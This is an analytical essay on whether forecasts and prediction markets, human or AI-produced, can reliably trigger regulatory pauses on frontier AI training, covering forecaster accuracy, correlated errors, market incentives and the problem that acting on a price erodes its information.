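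Extending a trend line did better than superforecasters' judgment in at least one case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated AI scores on ForecastBench and projected parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a wide margin of error. That was four months too late, whereas the median superforecaster's forecast may have been off by more than a year. Trend lines can also be wrong, as when progress on AISI's hacking tasks was faster than AISI's own estimates of the trend.

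Forecasts that underestimate the speed of AI progress can make a threshold trigger fire late or not at all. Suppose a disaster can happen this year only if AI gains some dangerous ability, and has a 10% chance of happening if it does. If a panel gives AI a 10% chance of gaining the ability, it will put the risk of disaster at 1%. If the true chance is 60%, the risk is 6%, and a trigger set at 5% should have fired. The biosecurity study shows how this could happen. Its participants judged that recent AI abilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times more likely. Anyone who expected AI to reach those abilities in 2030 would have left that increase out of a forecast for 2025.

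If a regulator corrected for this by scaling up every forecast about AI by a fixed factor, the correction could soon overshoot, because forecasters are already correcting themselves. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters on the institute's panel raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, twice as much as the experts did. Some forecasters have also reversed direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates for artificial general intelligence later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. It also notes that an aggregate can shift because different people are answering, even if nobody has changed their mind. A trigger based on a panel would need either a fixed membership or a way to separate changes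 in membership from changes in opinion.

### How good AI forecasters have become

If human forecasters are too slow and expensive, a regulator could use AI forecasters instead, as Abaluck proposes. ForecastBench is the longest-running test comparing the two. Each round has 500 questions. Software generates half of them from databases covering topics such as share prices and armed conflicts, and the other half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets. On 16 July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the questions from forecasting sites and markets. The institute regards these questions as the better test of judgment because they often concern novel events.

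The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for the gap in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 41% of the time. The result is consistent with parity but cannot prove it. The human scores date from 2024, and the people and the newer models answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

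Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected within days in *Not So Fast* (2026). It argues that the 2024 scores come from individuals who worked largely alone and had little chance to revise their forecasts, while its superforecasters normally discuss and update theirs. The company cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. It also objects that AI systems may be copying market prices, because the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions.

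Dominus' recalculation gives some support to the copying complaint. ForecastBench scores forecasters from 0 to 100 as (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so a forecaster who always says 50% gets 50. By Dominus' estimate, a system that repeated the market price given in its instructions would get 70.9. The institute's own baseline models got 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

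The baseline models have no access to news, which helps explain why they did little better than a coin toss when they weren't given a market price. The result still matters for a trigger, because there is no liquid market from which a model could copy the probability of an AI disaster. Abaluck's evaluators would have the labs' internal documents instead, but nobody has yet shown how much those documents improve a forecast.

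Metaculus compares AI forecasters, or bots, with up-to-date human forecasts. Each season, ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus hides the professionals' answers. It then compares the professionals' pooled forecast with that of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus (2026) reports that they had reached −1.25 by spring 2026, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

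The newest result, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is −0.26 (p = 0.935), which is no real evidence that the professionals are still ahead. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, whereas nine did in spring. In spring, the bots beat the professionals on questions with numerical answers but lost on yes-or-no questions, the kind a disaster trigger would use, although the samples were too small to settle the matter.

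In the Metaculus Cup, humans took the top two places in spring 2026. In summer, AI systems came first, second and fifth. The winner was a bot that Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, had built in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Luck plays a large part over fifty questions, and the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. But the Cup agrees with the other tests, and some sceptics have changed their minds. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and now considers them close. (De Neufville has since begun working with Preseen, one of the start-ups.)

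The best AI systems now seem to roughly equal the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. The Cup covers only four months, and capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test them over several years. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute also found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Abaluck's scheme depends on conditional questions, because each forecast assumes that a lab carries out its plans.

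### What cheap forecasts add to a trigger

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Scott Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast from FutureSearch and had it in five minutes. A regulator tracking five labs and five kinds of disaster over Abaluck's four time horizons would have 100 questions to forecast. Daily forecasts at $8 each would cost about $290,000 a year, while weekly human forecasts at $10,000 each would cost $52 million. AI evaluators that read a lab's entire code base would cost far more than $8 a question, but even at many times that price, daily AI forecasts would cost less than weekly human ones.

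Frequent forecasts make several parts of a trigger easier to run. The operator can open a new one-year question every day, so each forecast looks a full year ahead. A rule that requires four weeks above 5% can use 28 daily readings instead of four weekly ones. When a lab changes its plans, the evaluator can produce a new estimate the same afternoon, and the lab can find out which change lowers the risk most. Machines can also forecast questions too obscure to attract traders, and they write out their reasoning, which auditors can start from.

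Developers can also backtest a bot, which they cannot do with a person, by giving it only the information available on some past date and seeing what it would have forecast. A regulator could use such backtests to check an evaluator before trusting it, but they are easy to get wrong. In its overview *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus distrusts several claims of superhuman accuracy because news of the outcome may have leaked into the search results or the model's training. Telling a model to pretend it does not know the answer works poorly. It is safer to test a model on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, though this means waiting for them to resolve.

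### When the forecasters share their errors

Running the same model 28 times removes some of its random variation, but leaves any mistake that it makes every time. Using several models helps only as far as their mistakes differ. If each of *n* forecasts has a typical error σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If five evaluators are each typically wrong by 2 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by 0.9 points. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the average is typically wrong by 1.8 points, and adding a hundred more evaluators would barely help. Averaging does not reduce a bias they all share, such as underrating the speed of AI progress.

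Metaculus' results suggest that shared errors are a problem for bots. In summer 2026 the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but a pool of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Independent mistakes should mostly have cancelled out in so large a pool. In spring, pools of two to ten bots did better than the single best bot, but accuracy fell as the pool grew beyond ten. Some developers now choose models because their errors differ. One of the best open-source bots includes xAI's Grok for this reason, alongside models from other leading labs.

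Abaluck's plan to build evaluators on different companies' models would provide some of this variety. But the companies train their models on much of the same text, so agreement among the models can be weaker evidence than it seems. When Alexander asked about the chance of halving the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States by 2040, FutureSearch's forecast was 7%, Preseen's was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%. The forecasts may be close because all three are right or because they relied on the same few facts.

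People and markets are becoming less useful as an independent check on AI forecasters. In one experiment with 991 participants, an AI assistant made human forecasters 24–28% more accurate, so a sensible panel will use one. Bots also trade on prediction markets. For example, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. Bots use market prices in their forecasts too. A regulator that required a market, a human panel and an AI evaluator all to pass 5% might therefore believe it had three independent estimates when much of the information behind them came from one source.

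Tournaments can also encourage bot designs that work badly for a disaster trigger. In Metaculus' autumn 2025 contest, 38% of winners set a minimum and maximum for their forecasts, and higher-placed winners did so more often. These limits keep a bot from losing a whole season's points through one confident mistake. But a bot with a minimum of 3% will report 3% for a disaster whose real chance is 0.1%, and a minimum of 6% would keep the example trigger permanently on.

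## Can catastrophes that are rare, distant or final be forecast well enough?

Elections are well suited to forecasting because they fall on known dates, pollsters measure opinion beforehand, and everyone soon learns which forecasts were right. An AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity has never happened, so forecasters have no past frequency to start from. Someone who gives it a 2% chance by 2100 will probably not live long enough to find out whether it happens.

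The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament offers a partial test of whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to forecasts of catastrophe. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' short-term accuracy with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100 and found correlations close to zero in every case. A regulator therefore could not have used the short-term record to decide whose long-term forecast to trust. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Assuming no change works well for rare events in almost every year, but a forecast made that way would never set off a trigger.

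Estimates of very small probabilities are also unstable. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post from the institute, notes that people usually treat a tiny chance as zero, but overrate it once they are asked to think about it. Forecasters would have to think about it every week to supply a trigger, which could push their estimates too high.

### How many questions it takes to check a 1% forecast

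Suppose Dan gives a 1% chance to each of a long list of events, and 3% of them happen. If he also understates higher risks threefold, a trigger set to fire when his forecast reaches 5% will not fire until the true risk is about 15%.

Over 100 resolved questions, Clara should see one event on average and Dan three, but luck can easily hide the difference. Dan has a 42% chance of seeing two or fewer, and Clara has an 8% chance of seeing three or more. The regulator would learn almost nothing from exactly two events, since that result has an 18% chance for Clara and 23% for Dan.

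With about 260 questions, the regulator could reject any forecaster if six or more of the events happened. This test would wrongly reject Clara about 5% of the time and catch Dan about 80% of the time. Telling 0.1% from 0.3% with the same confidence would take about 2,600 questions.

A forecasting platform could assemble 260 questions about unlikely events such as coups and bank failures. Passing that test would show that a forecaster predicts those events well, but not necessarily AI disasters. With one question a year about an AI disaster, the same test would take 260 years. Asking separately about each lab or country would produce more questions, but the calculation assumes that the questions are independent, and a single flaw shared by many AI systems could determine the answers to dozens of them at once.

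### Bets that pay too late or not at all

A market gives people a financial reason to correct a wrong forecast, provided they expect to collect their winnings. A trader who thinks human extinction is 20% likely gains nothing by buying the contract, because it pays only if she is dead, while anyone who sells it keeps the money if humanity survives. A reader commenting on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay from the forecasting group Sentinel, quotes the reasoning of people who bet against extinction as "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead". With these incentives, the price should stay near zero whatever traders believe.

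The problem is milder for lesser catastrophes. Suppose a trader puts the chance of a disaster at 10%, but thinks there is only a 30% chance that she would survive it and the exchange would still pay her. A contract that pays $1 if the disaster happens is then worth about 3 cents to her, which is too low to set off a trigger at 5%.

Two people can bet on human extinction if the optimist pays the pessimist first. The pessimist receives $100 now and repays it with interest in ten years if humanity survives. She would owe $163 on an ordinary loan at 5% interest, but if she puts the chance of extinction by then at 20%, she should be willing to promise up to $204. The terms would reflect both her beliefs and how far the lender trusts her to repay.

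Distant contracts have a separate problem, which is that they tie up money. At 5% interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth

$1 / 1.05¹⁰ ≈ $0.61

today. A trader who pays 90 cents for it loses money even though she is sure to win. An overpriced disaster contract can therefore stay overpriced. If the true chance of a disaster within ten years is 5% and the contract trades at 12 cents, someone who bets against it puts up 88 cents and expects 95 cents back in ten years. The bank would give her $1.43.

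Even a one-year contract has this problem at the prices that matter to a trigger. If the true chance is 1% and the contract trades at 5.5 cents, betting against it returns 4.8% on average, slightly less than the bank pays. So a few nervous or careless buyers could keep the price above 5 cents, and the example rule would stop training over a 1% risk.

Exchanges can fix much of this by paying interest. The Sentinel essay mentions a market on the 2028 US presidential election that pays 4% a year. If an exchange invested the dollar behind each ten-year contract at 4% and gave the winner the proceeds, the contract that is certain to pay out would be worth about 91 cents instead of 61. Interest doesn't help a trader who expects to die before the contract pays out.

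### Experts and superforecasters on catastrophe

A regulator can avoid both payment problems by paying a panel a fee for its forecasts, but the forecasts then depend heavily on who is on the panel. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute. The tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within a five-year period. For extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the figures were 3% and 0.38%.

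Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuasive ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months neither side had changed the other's views much. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of being proved wrong. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

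The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. It reports that the concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

The latest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, which answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. These figures cover only experts, so they do not show whether superforecasters' estimates have moved closer to the experts'.

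The table applies a hypothetical threshold of 5% by 2100 to each forecast.

| Panel | Event by 2100 | Forecast | Does a 5% trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 12% | Yes |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 2.13% | No |
| Concerned group, follow-up | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 20% | Yes |
| Sceptical group, follow-up | Same | 0.12% | No |
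| Experts, 2026, assuming rapid progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 10% | Yes |
| Experts, 2026, assuming slow progress | Same | 2% | No |

Someone still has to choose the members of a mixed panel, and that choice can determine the result. If ten members say 12% and eleven say 2%, the median is 2%, but replacing one sceptic with a worried expert raises it to 12%. If the trigger lies between those two figures, whoever appoints that one member decides whether companies may train models.

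The choice of panel would matter less if the threshold were far outside the range of disagreement. The 2022 experts' 12% comes to only about 0.16% a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100. Neither group's forecast would have come close to triggering a rule that required a 5% chance of a catastrophe that large within the next year.

The definition of the event can change the forecast just as much. In a study reported by the University of Queensland (2026), experts assessed 24 types of AI risk and judged that 18 each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. With pragmatic measures in place, 5 were still above 10%. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, the research team's summary, describes a panel of 272 experts and a broad definition of catastrophe that includes financial losses above $100 billion. Americans reported nearly $21 billion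 of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so five such years would exceed $100 billion. A trigger set at 5% over five years would fire for all 18 risks under this definition, while the institute's experts gave at most a 1% chance to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

If nobody can wait for the outcome, the organiser has to pay forecasters on some other basis. Under *reciprocal scoring*, the organiser splits skilled forecasters into separate teams and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she thinks the other team is careful and well informed, she should expect its median to be close to the truth, so her best prediction of it is her own honest estimate. She gets paid within weeks, which solves both payment problems.

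Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. On 4 and 5 June 2021, participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win a prize for the best Brier score, a second for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On a scale where lower is better, median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. Rewarding people for matching the panel worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy. The Brier group did slightly better on a secondary measure that used the whole range of each forecast.

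That is good evidence for questions that resolve in under four weeks and have plenty of data, but the argument for using the method on distant catastrophes is weaker. Karger, Monrad and colleagues point out that forecasters could also win by all giving the same low-effort answer. One person known to work carefully can prevent this, but only if everyone expects careful work to lead to the same number. In the 2022 tournament, months of careful work led to two different numbers, 12% and 2%.

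The method also penalises forecasters for knowing something the other team does not. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But if the fact is in a lab's confidential training logs, none of them will find it, and a forecaster who has seen the logs earns more by ignoring them. Errors shared by most forecasters cause the same problem. Someone who foresaw the pace of AI progress in 2022, and knew that most superforecasters did not, would have scored better by reporting a slower pace.

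The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030. People with higher scores estimated lower risks. The five AI experts in the top fifth gave a median 3% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts. A regulator who gave more weight to high scorers would have lowered the forecast below the 5% threshold. However, the scores may partly measure how well people know their colleagues. Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

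### Markets that settle themselves

A self-resolving market extends the idea to a sequence of forecasts. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose that forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports, and give a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed chance. The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Each of the others gets a payment based on whether her report moved the market towards the final one. If the previous report was *q*₀, hers is *q* and the final one is *r*, the payment is proportional to

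*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))

Suppose she raises the forecast from 4% to 6%. If the final report is 7%, she earns 0.0088 units. If it is 3%, she loses 0.0083.

A forecaster might still try to mislead those who report after her. The design guards against this by putting enough forecasters with new information between her and the final report to make her influence on it negligible. The closing time is random, so no forecaster knows that her report is the final one until it is too late to exploit that.

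Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that forecasters have a *common prior*. They all start from the same probabilities before seeing any private evidence, so they disagree only because they have seen different things. Such forecasters should converge as they learn what the others know. The AI experts and superforecasters did not converge, which suggests that the assumption fails on the subject for which a trigger would need it.

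Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, consider two populations of traders who start from different priors. If the final forecaster belongs to one population and ignores the other, the payments follow the first population's beliefs, and members of the second do better by reporting something they do not believe. Brown and McCormick conclude that the mechanism is not generally truthful in this case. They suggest two possible remedies. One is to settle the market only if the last few prices are close together, but a market split between 2% and 12% might then never settle. The other is to place trusted forecasters at the end, but the regulator would then have to choose a panel again.

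The proof also assumes that forecasts do not affect the outcome, but a trigger is designed to make them affect it. Srinivasan and colleagues call for empirical tests and warn that the probabilities of extreme outcomes may be hard to elicit.

Simpler designs have less theory behind them. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes ordinary markets that pay out on their own final price as bubbles without a fundamental value. One set of markets on whether scientific findings would replicate settled this way because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected payouts based on real outcomes, so their accuracy is not evidence that the method works. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money version in which a random draw, weighted by the final price, picks the winners. It claims that participants would share their evidence in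 a chat and trade honestly, but part of the supporting argument is informal. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes letting traders submit evidence as well as bets, but finds that the usual guarantees of honesty do not straightforwardly apply when the same people trade and check the evidence.

Questions settled by opinion are also easy to misread. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of its own members would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. That is a forecast about the panel, and it matches the chance of the technology arriving only if the members judge correctly. Similarly, a prediction that 30% of members will call progress rapid does not mean that rapid progress has a 30% chance. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute itself made this kind of mistake and revised its report after readers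 found that it had misdescribed answers to a question about the panel's later views.

### Smaller events that resolve sooner

Forecasters could instead predict smaller events that might precede a catastrophe and that ordinary evidence can settle. The monthly panel estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, happens by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 16% to 18% by 2031, or about 3% a year. Because the two groups nearly agree, the choice between them would matter much less. Bettors could also collect their winnings after an event of this size.

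But forecasters who agree about smaller events still disagree about the catastrophe. After the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%, still six times as high. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what would happen after that milestone, which no record of forecasting milestones can settle.

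A small disaster could make a large one less likely. Some members of the monthly panel expected warning events to prompt protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. A regulator who automatically raised the catastrophe forecast after every accident would miss this effect.

The practical alternative is to tie the action to the smaller event itself. The Sentinel essay suggests that a funder could promise $100 million for defences once an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage. The funder could also release money earlier, when a trusted forecast puts the probability of such an attack at 5%, 50% or 75%. People who disagree about extinction could support the same promise, and even someone who thinks such an attack will never happen can make the promise at little expected cost.

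The essay also warns against relying on a fixed list of threats. If governments defend heavily against biological weapons, an attacker may choose another method. The forecast used in a rule about one kind of attack could then fall while the overall danger stayed the same.

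## Does acting on a price destroy the information in it?

Suppose the chance of an AI disaster within a year is 12% if companies keep training frontier models and 2% if they pause, and traders know both figures. A rule imposes a pause when a contract that pays $1 if the disaster happens trades above 5 cents. If traders expect a pause, the contract trades at 2 cents, so the rule does not impose one. If they expect no pause, the contract trades at 12 cents, so the rule imposes one. Traders are wrong in both cases, so neither price can last.

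Requiring the price to stay above 5 cents for four weeks doesn't solve this. On day 27 traders can see that a pause is coming, so they sell, the price drops to 2 cents, and the four weeks start again.

The price can settle only if traders are unsure whether the pause will happen. If they put its chance at 70%, the contract is worth 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5 cents. This is exactly the threshold, so small fluctuations decide whether the rule fires. But many other levels of risk lead to the same price, as the table shows for a pause that always cuts the risk to a sixth.

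| Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause | Price that can last | Chance of a pause at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | 3 cents | 0% |
| 6% | 1% | 5 cents | 20% |
| 12% | 2% | 5 cents | 70% |
| 20% | 3.3% | 5 cents | 90% |
| 36% | 6% | 6 cents | 100% |

The price is 5 cents for every risk between 5% and 30%, so a regulator cannot use it to tell a 6% risk from a 20% one. The rule works at 36% because the risk stays above the threshold even during a pause. It would also work at 12% if a pause cut the risk only to 7%. The problem arises when the action brings the risk back below the threshold, which is what a regulator would want.

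Making the rule advisory can reduce the problem but does not remove it, because traders respond to what they expect officials to do, whether or not the law requires it. If officials impose the pause only 30% of the time when the price is above 5 cents, a contract on the 12% risk is worth 9 cents, still above the threshold. But training then continues 70% of the time despite a 12% risk.

### What the regulator must already know

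Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, give the fullest account of when someone can learn from a price that already anticipates their decision. One of their examples is a company board that may dismiss its chief executive. A middling share price could mean that the chief executive is bad and shareholders expect a dismissal, or that the chief executive is not quite bad enough to dismiss. The model rests on one equation:

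price = value without intervention + (probability of intervention × change in value it causes)

For the 12% risk above, this is 12 + 0.7 × (−10) = 5.

In the model, traders know the firm's true condition. The decision-maker sees the price and also has an independent estimate, which can be wrong by up to a fixed amount. No rule requires the decision-maker to act at a particular price, only a judgment that the firm is in bad enough shape. The AI equivalent is a regulator who wants a pause whenever the risk without one is above 5%. If she always paused exactly when the risk was above that threshold, a price of 2 cents could mean either that the risk without a pause is 2% and traders expect no pause, or that it is 12% and traders expect a pause to lower it.

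If her own estimate of the risk is precise enough, she can rule out one of the two explanations and work out the exact risk from the price. This is hardest at the threshold, where she must tell a risk of just over 5% from one of about 0.8%. These are 4.2 points apart, so her estimate must never be wrong by more than about 2.1 points.

If her estimate is moderately good, with errors just inside that limit, she can still make the right decisions, but traders' expectations can also lead her to make mistaken ones. Suppose traders think she might intervene in some marginal cases. Prices in those cases shift to resemble prices in bad cases, so she struggles to tell them apart and sometimes does intervene. Bond and colleagues find that a decision-maker who watches share prices may then intervene too much, while one who watches debt prices may intervene too little.

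If the regulator's estimate of the risk is poor, no set of prices is consistent with her behaviour. The proof is short when she knows only the price. If two levels of risk had the same price, she would treat them alike, but the contract would then be worth different amounts at the two levels, so their prices should differ. If every level had its own price, she could infer the risk and act as she wished, but her actions would then give some levels the same price. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which market makers stop offering prices over some range because they would lose money.

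A market can therefore add to a regulator's own knowledge but cannot replace it, even if traders know everything, as the model generously assumes. The two-point standard is hard to meet for AI disasters, given that the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned and sceptical groups were almost 20 points apart.

The problem disappears if intervention lowers the value of the security. Bond and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who sells off a failing bank's assets cheaply to repay depositors. A bank in worse condition already has a lower share price, and the expected sale lowers it further, so each price corresponds to one condition. Danger raises the price of a disaster contract, so the equivalent action would have to raise it further by making a disaster more likely. A contract on the harm that a pause prevents will always have the problem if the pause works. Shares in an AI company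 would fall if investors expected a pause, but they also fall for many reasons unrelated to danger.

Economists first met this problem in monetary policy. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, studied central banks that try to keep private inflation forecasts on target. If a central bank always adjusts policy until the forecast is 2%, the forecast will always be 2% and will no longer help the bank decide what to change. They found that such a strict policy typically has no equilibrium, and that looser rules based on forecasts often have several. They argued that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy.

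Real markets show signs of the effect too. *Self-Destroying Prophecies?* (Birchler and Facchinetti, 2007) cites a study of American banks by DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues. When a troubled bank did unexpectedly badly in an official inspection, the extra interest investors demanded on its bonds fell, apparently because they expected regulators to step in. Anyone judging the bank's health by its bond price alone would have concluded that it had improved.

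### Why traders might stop sharing what they know

So far we have assumed that traders know the true risk. In practice, someone has to discover it and trade on it, and a trigger can make both less profitable. Suppose a trader discovers that the risk without a pause is 12%, while everyone else believes it is 2% and the contract trades at 2 cents. Without a trigger, she can keep buying until the price approaches 12 cents. With a trigger at 5 cents, a higher price causes a pause that makes her contracts worth only 2 cents each. She does best to stop buying just below 5 cents, so the regulator never learns that the risk is 12%.

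*Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) describes two further ways in which information can be lost. Government help for firms in trouble makes the firms' values swing less, so researching them is less profitable. Traders who already have information may also bet less on it. *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2011) attributes this second effect to traders' dislike of risk. When a government acts on its own information, its help partly protects traders if they have misjudged a firm, so they are willing to bet more. That protection shrinks as the government relies more on the price.

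In Bond and Goldstein's model, a government should therefore give the price less weight than a statistician would recommend, at least for moderate corrective actions. They suggest that an official who is overconfident in their own information could achieve this. The government should give the price more weight than the statistician would when its action amplifies the original problem, as when it closes weak banks. The model uses smooth transfers of money to a single firm, so it applies only loosely to an AI pause. It also predicts a less informative price, which is a milder result than no equilibrium.

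The two theories differ on whether a regulator should publish her own estimate of the risk. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott find that publishing it removes the mistaken outcomes that can arise when the estimate is moderately good, but doesn't solve the problem when the estimate is poor. Bond and Goldstein find that publication takes away part of traders' advantage, so they trade less and the price becomes less informative. The first model assumes that the price reflects everything traders know whether or not she publishes, which is doubtful for a thinly traded contract on AI. Both theories are compatible with publishing the regulator's policy, and Bond and Goldstein find that traders bet more when they know what the government is trying to achieve. Publishing the estimate also has a practical drawback, since a bank may give a supervisor less access if it expects her to publish her findings,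 and an AI lab might do the same.

### Bank bonds that convert at a market price

After the 2008 financial crisis, several economists proposed something similar to the forecast trigger, called a contingent convertible bond, or CoCo. A CoCo is a loan to a bank that turns into shares when the bank gets into trouble, so the bank no longer has to repay it. Some wanted the conversion to happen automatically once the bank's share price fell below a set level.

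The terms of conversion determine whether existing shareholders gain or lose. Suppose a bank's $10 bond converts into shares when the share price reaches $5. If the bondholder receives half a share, the bank has cancelled a $10 debt for $2.50 of shares, and existing shareholders gain. If the bondholder receives four shares, worth $20, existing shareholders lose.

*On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2015) argues that the share price has a single equilibrium only if traders expect neither side to gain from conversion. Suppose the trigger is $5 and the shares are worth $3.50 without conversion and $5.50 with it. Traders who expect a conversion will pay more than $5, which prevents it, as in the AI example. If conversion hurts shareholders instead, shares worth $5.50 without conversion might trade at $3.50 because traders expect one, and the low price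 then causes it.

In *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error in the proof. They showed that if prices move continuously over time, a single equilibrium can exist for bonds whose conversion penalises shareholders. Glasserman and Nouri independently reached the same conclusion. The result helps bank regulators who want to punish reckless shareholders. It does not help an AI trigger, because a successful pause resembles the other kind of conversion, which moves the price back across the threshold.

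Nobody could test these theories on real bonds because, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018), every CoCo issued by then used an accounting measure as its trigger. Accounting triggers have a flaw too, because they react late. American banks that failed in the crisis still had positive capital on their books, on average, when regulators closed them, yet their losses came to about 25% of their assets. The choice between accounting and market triggers resembles the one between capability and forecast triggers for AI.

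*An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital Triggering Mechanisms* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2011) tested market triggers in a laboratory with 424 students. In each round, ten traders had 110 seconds to trade an asset with a true value between $2 and $8. The right decision was to convert the asset if that value was below $5. Conversion added $2 to the value in some sessions and subtracted $2 in others. In one set of sessions, a fixed trigger converted the asset whenever the median price was below $5. In a second set, students playing regulators saw the median price and earned money for correct decisions. A third set also had regulators, and added a market in tickets that paid $1 if the regulator converted the asset.

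Without conversions, the median price was within 21 cents of the true value on average, so the students could trade well enough to reveal that value. Conversions caused frequent errors.

| Who decided | Errors when conversion added $2 (like a successful pause) | Errors when conversion subtracted $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | 38% for values of $3 to $5, 3% otherwise | 33% for values of $5 to $7, none otherwise |
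| Regulator who saw the price | 25% for values of $3 to $7, 3% otherwise | 8% over all values |
| Regulator who also saw the ticket price | 12% over all values | 12% over all values |

The left-hand column matters most for AI. Under the fixed trigger, prices clustered around $5 when the true value was between $3 and $5, much as the theory predicts. Nearly all the mistakes were missed conversions just below the threshold. A 5% AI rule with the same flaw would tend to miss necessary pauses when the danger was moderately above 5%, and would work better when the danger was extreme. Regulators also missed some conversions, but they more often converted when they should not have.

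Davis and Prescott (2017) compared the two methods again in a later experiment with 234 students. Regulators made fewer errors than a fixed trigger when conversion lowered the asset's value, and more when conversion raised it. For an action like a pause, this is modest evidence in favour of an automatic rule over an official who reads the same price. But the students traded for under two minutes in markets of ten people. The experimenters had also fixed the asset's value, and traders could largely work it out, whereas no one knows the true risk of an AI disaster that well.

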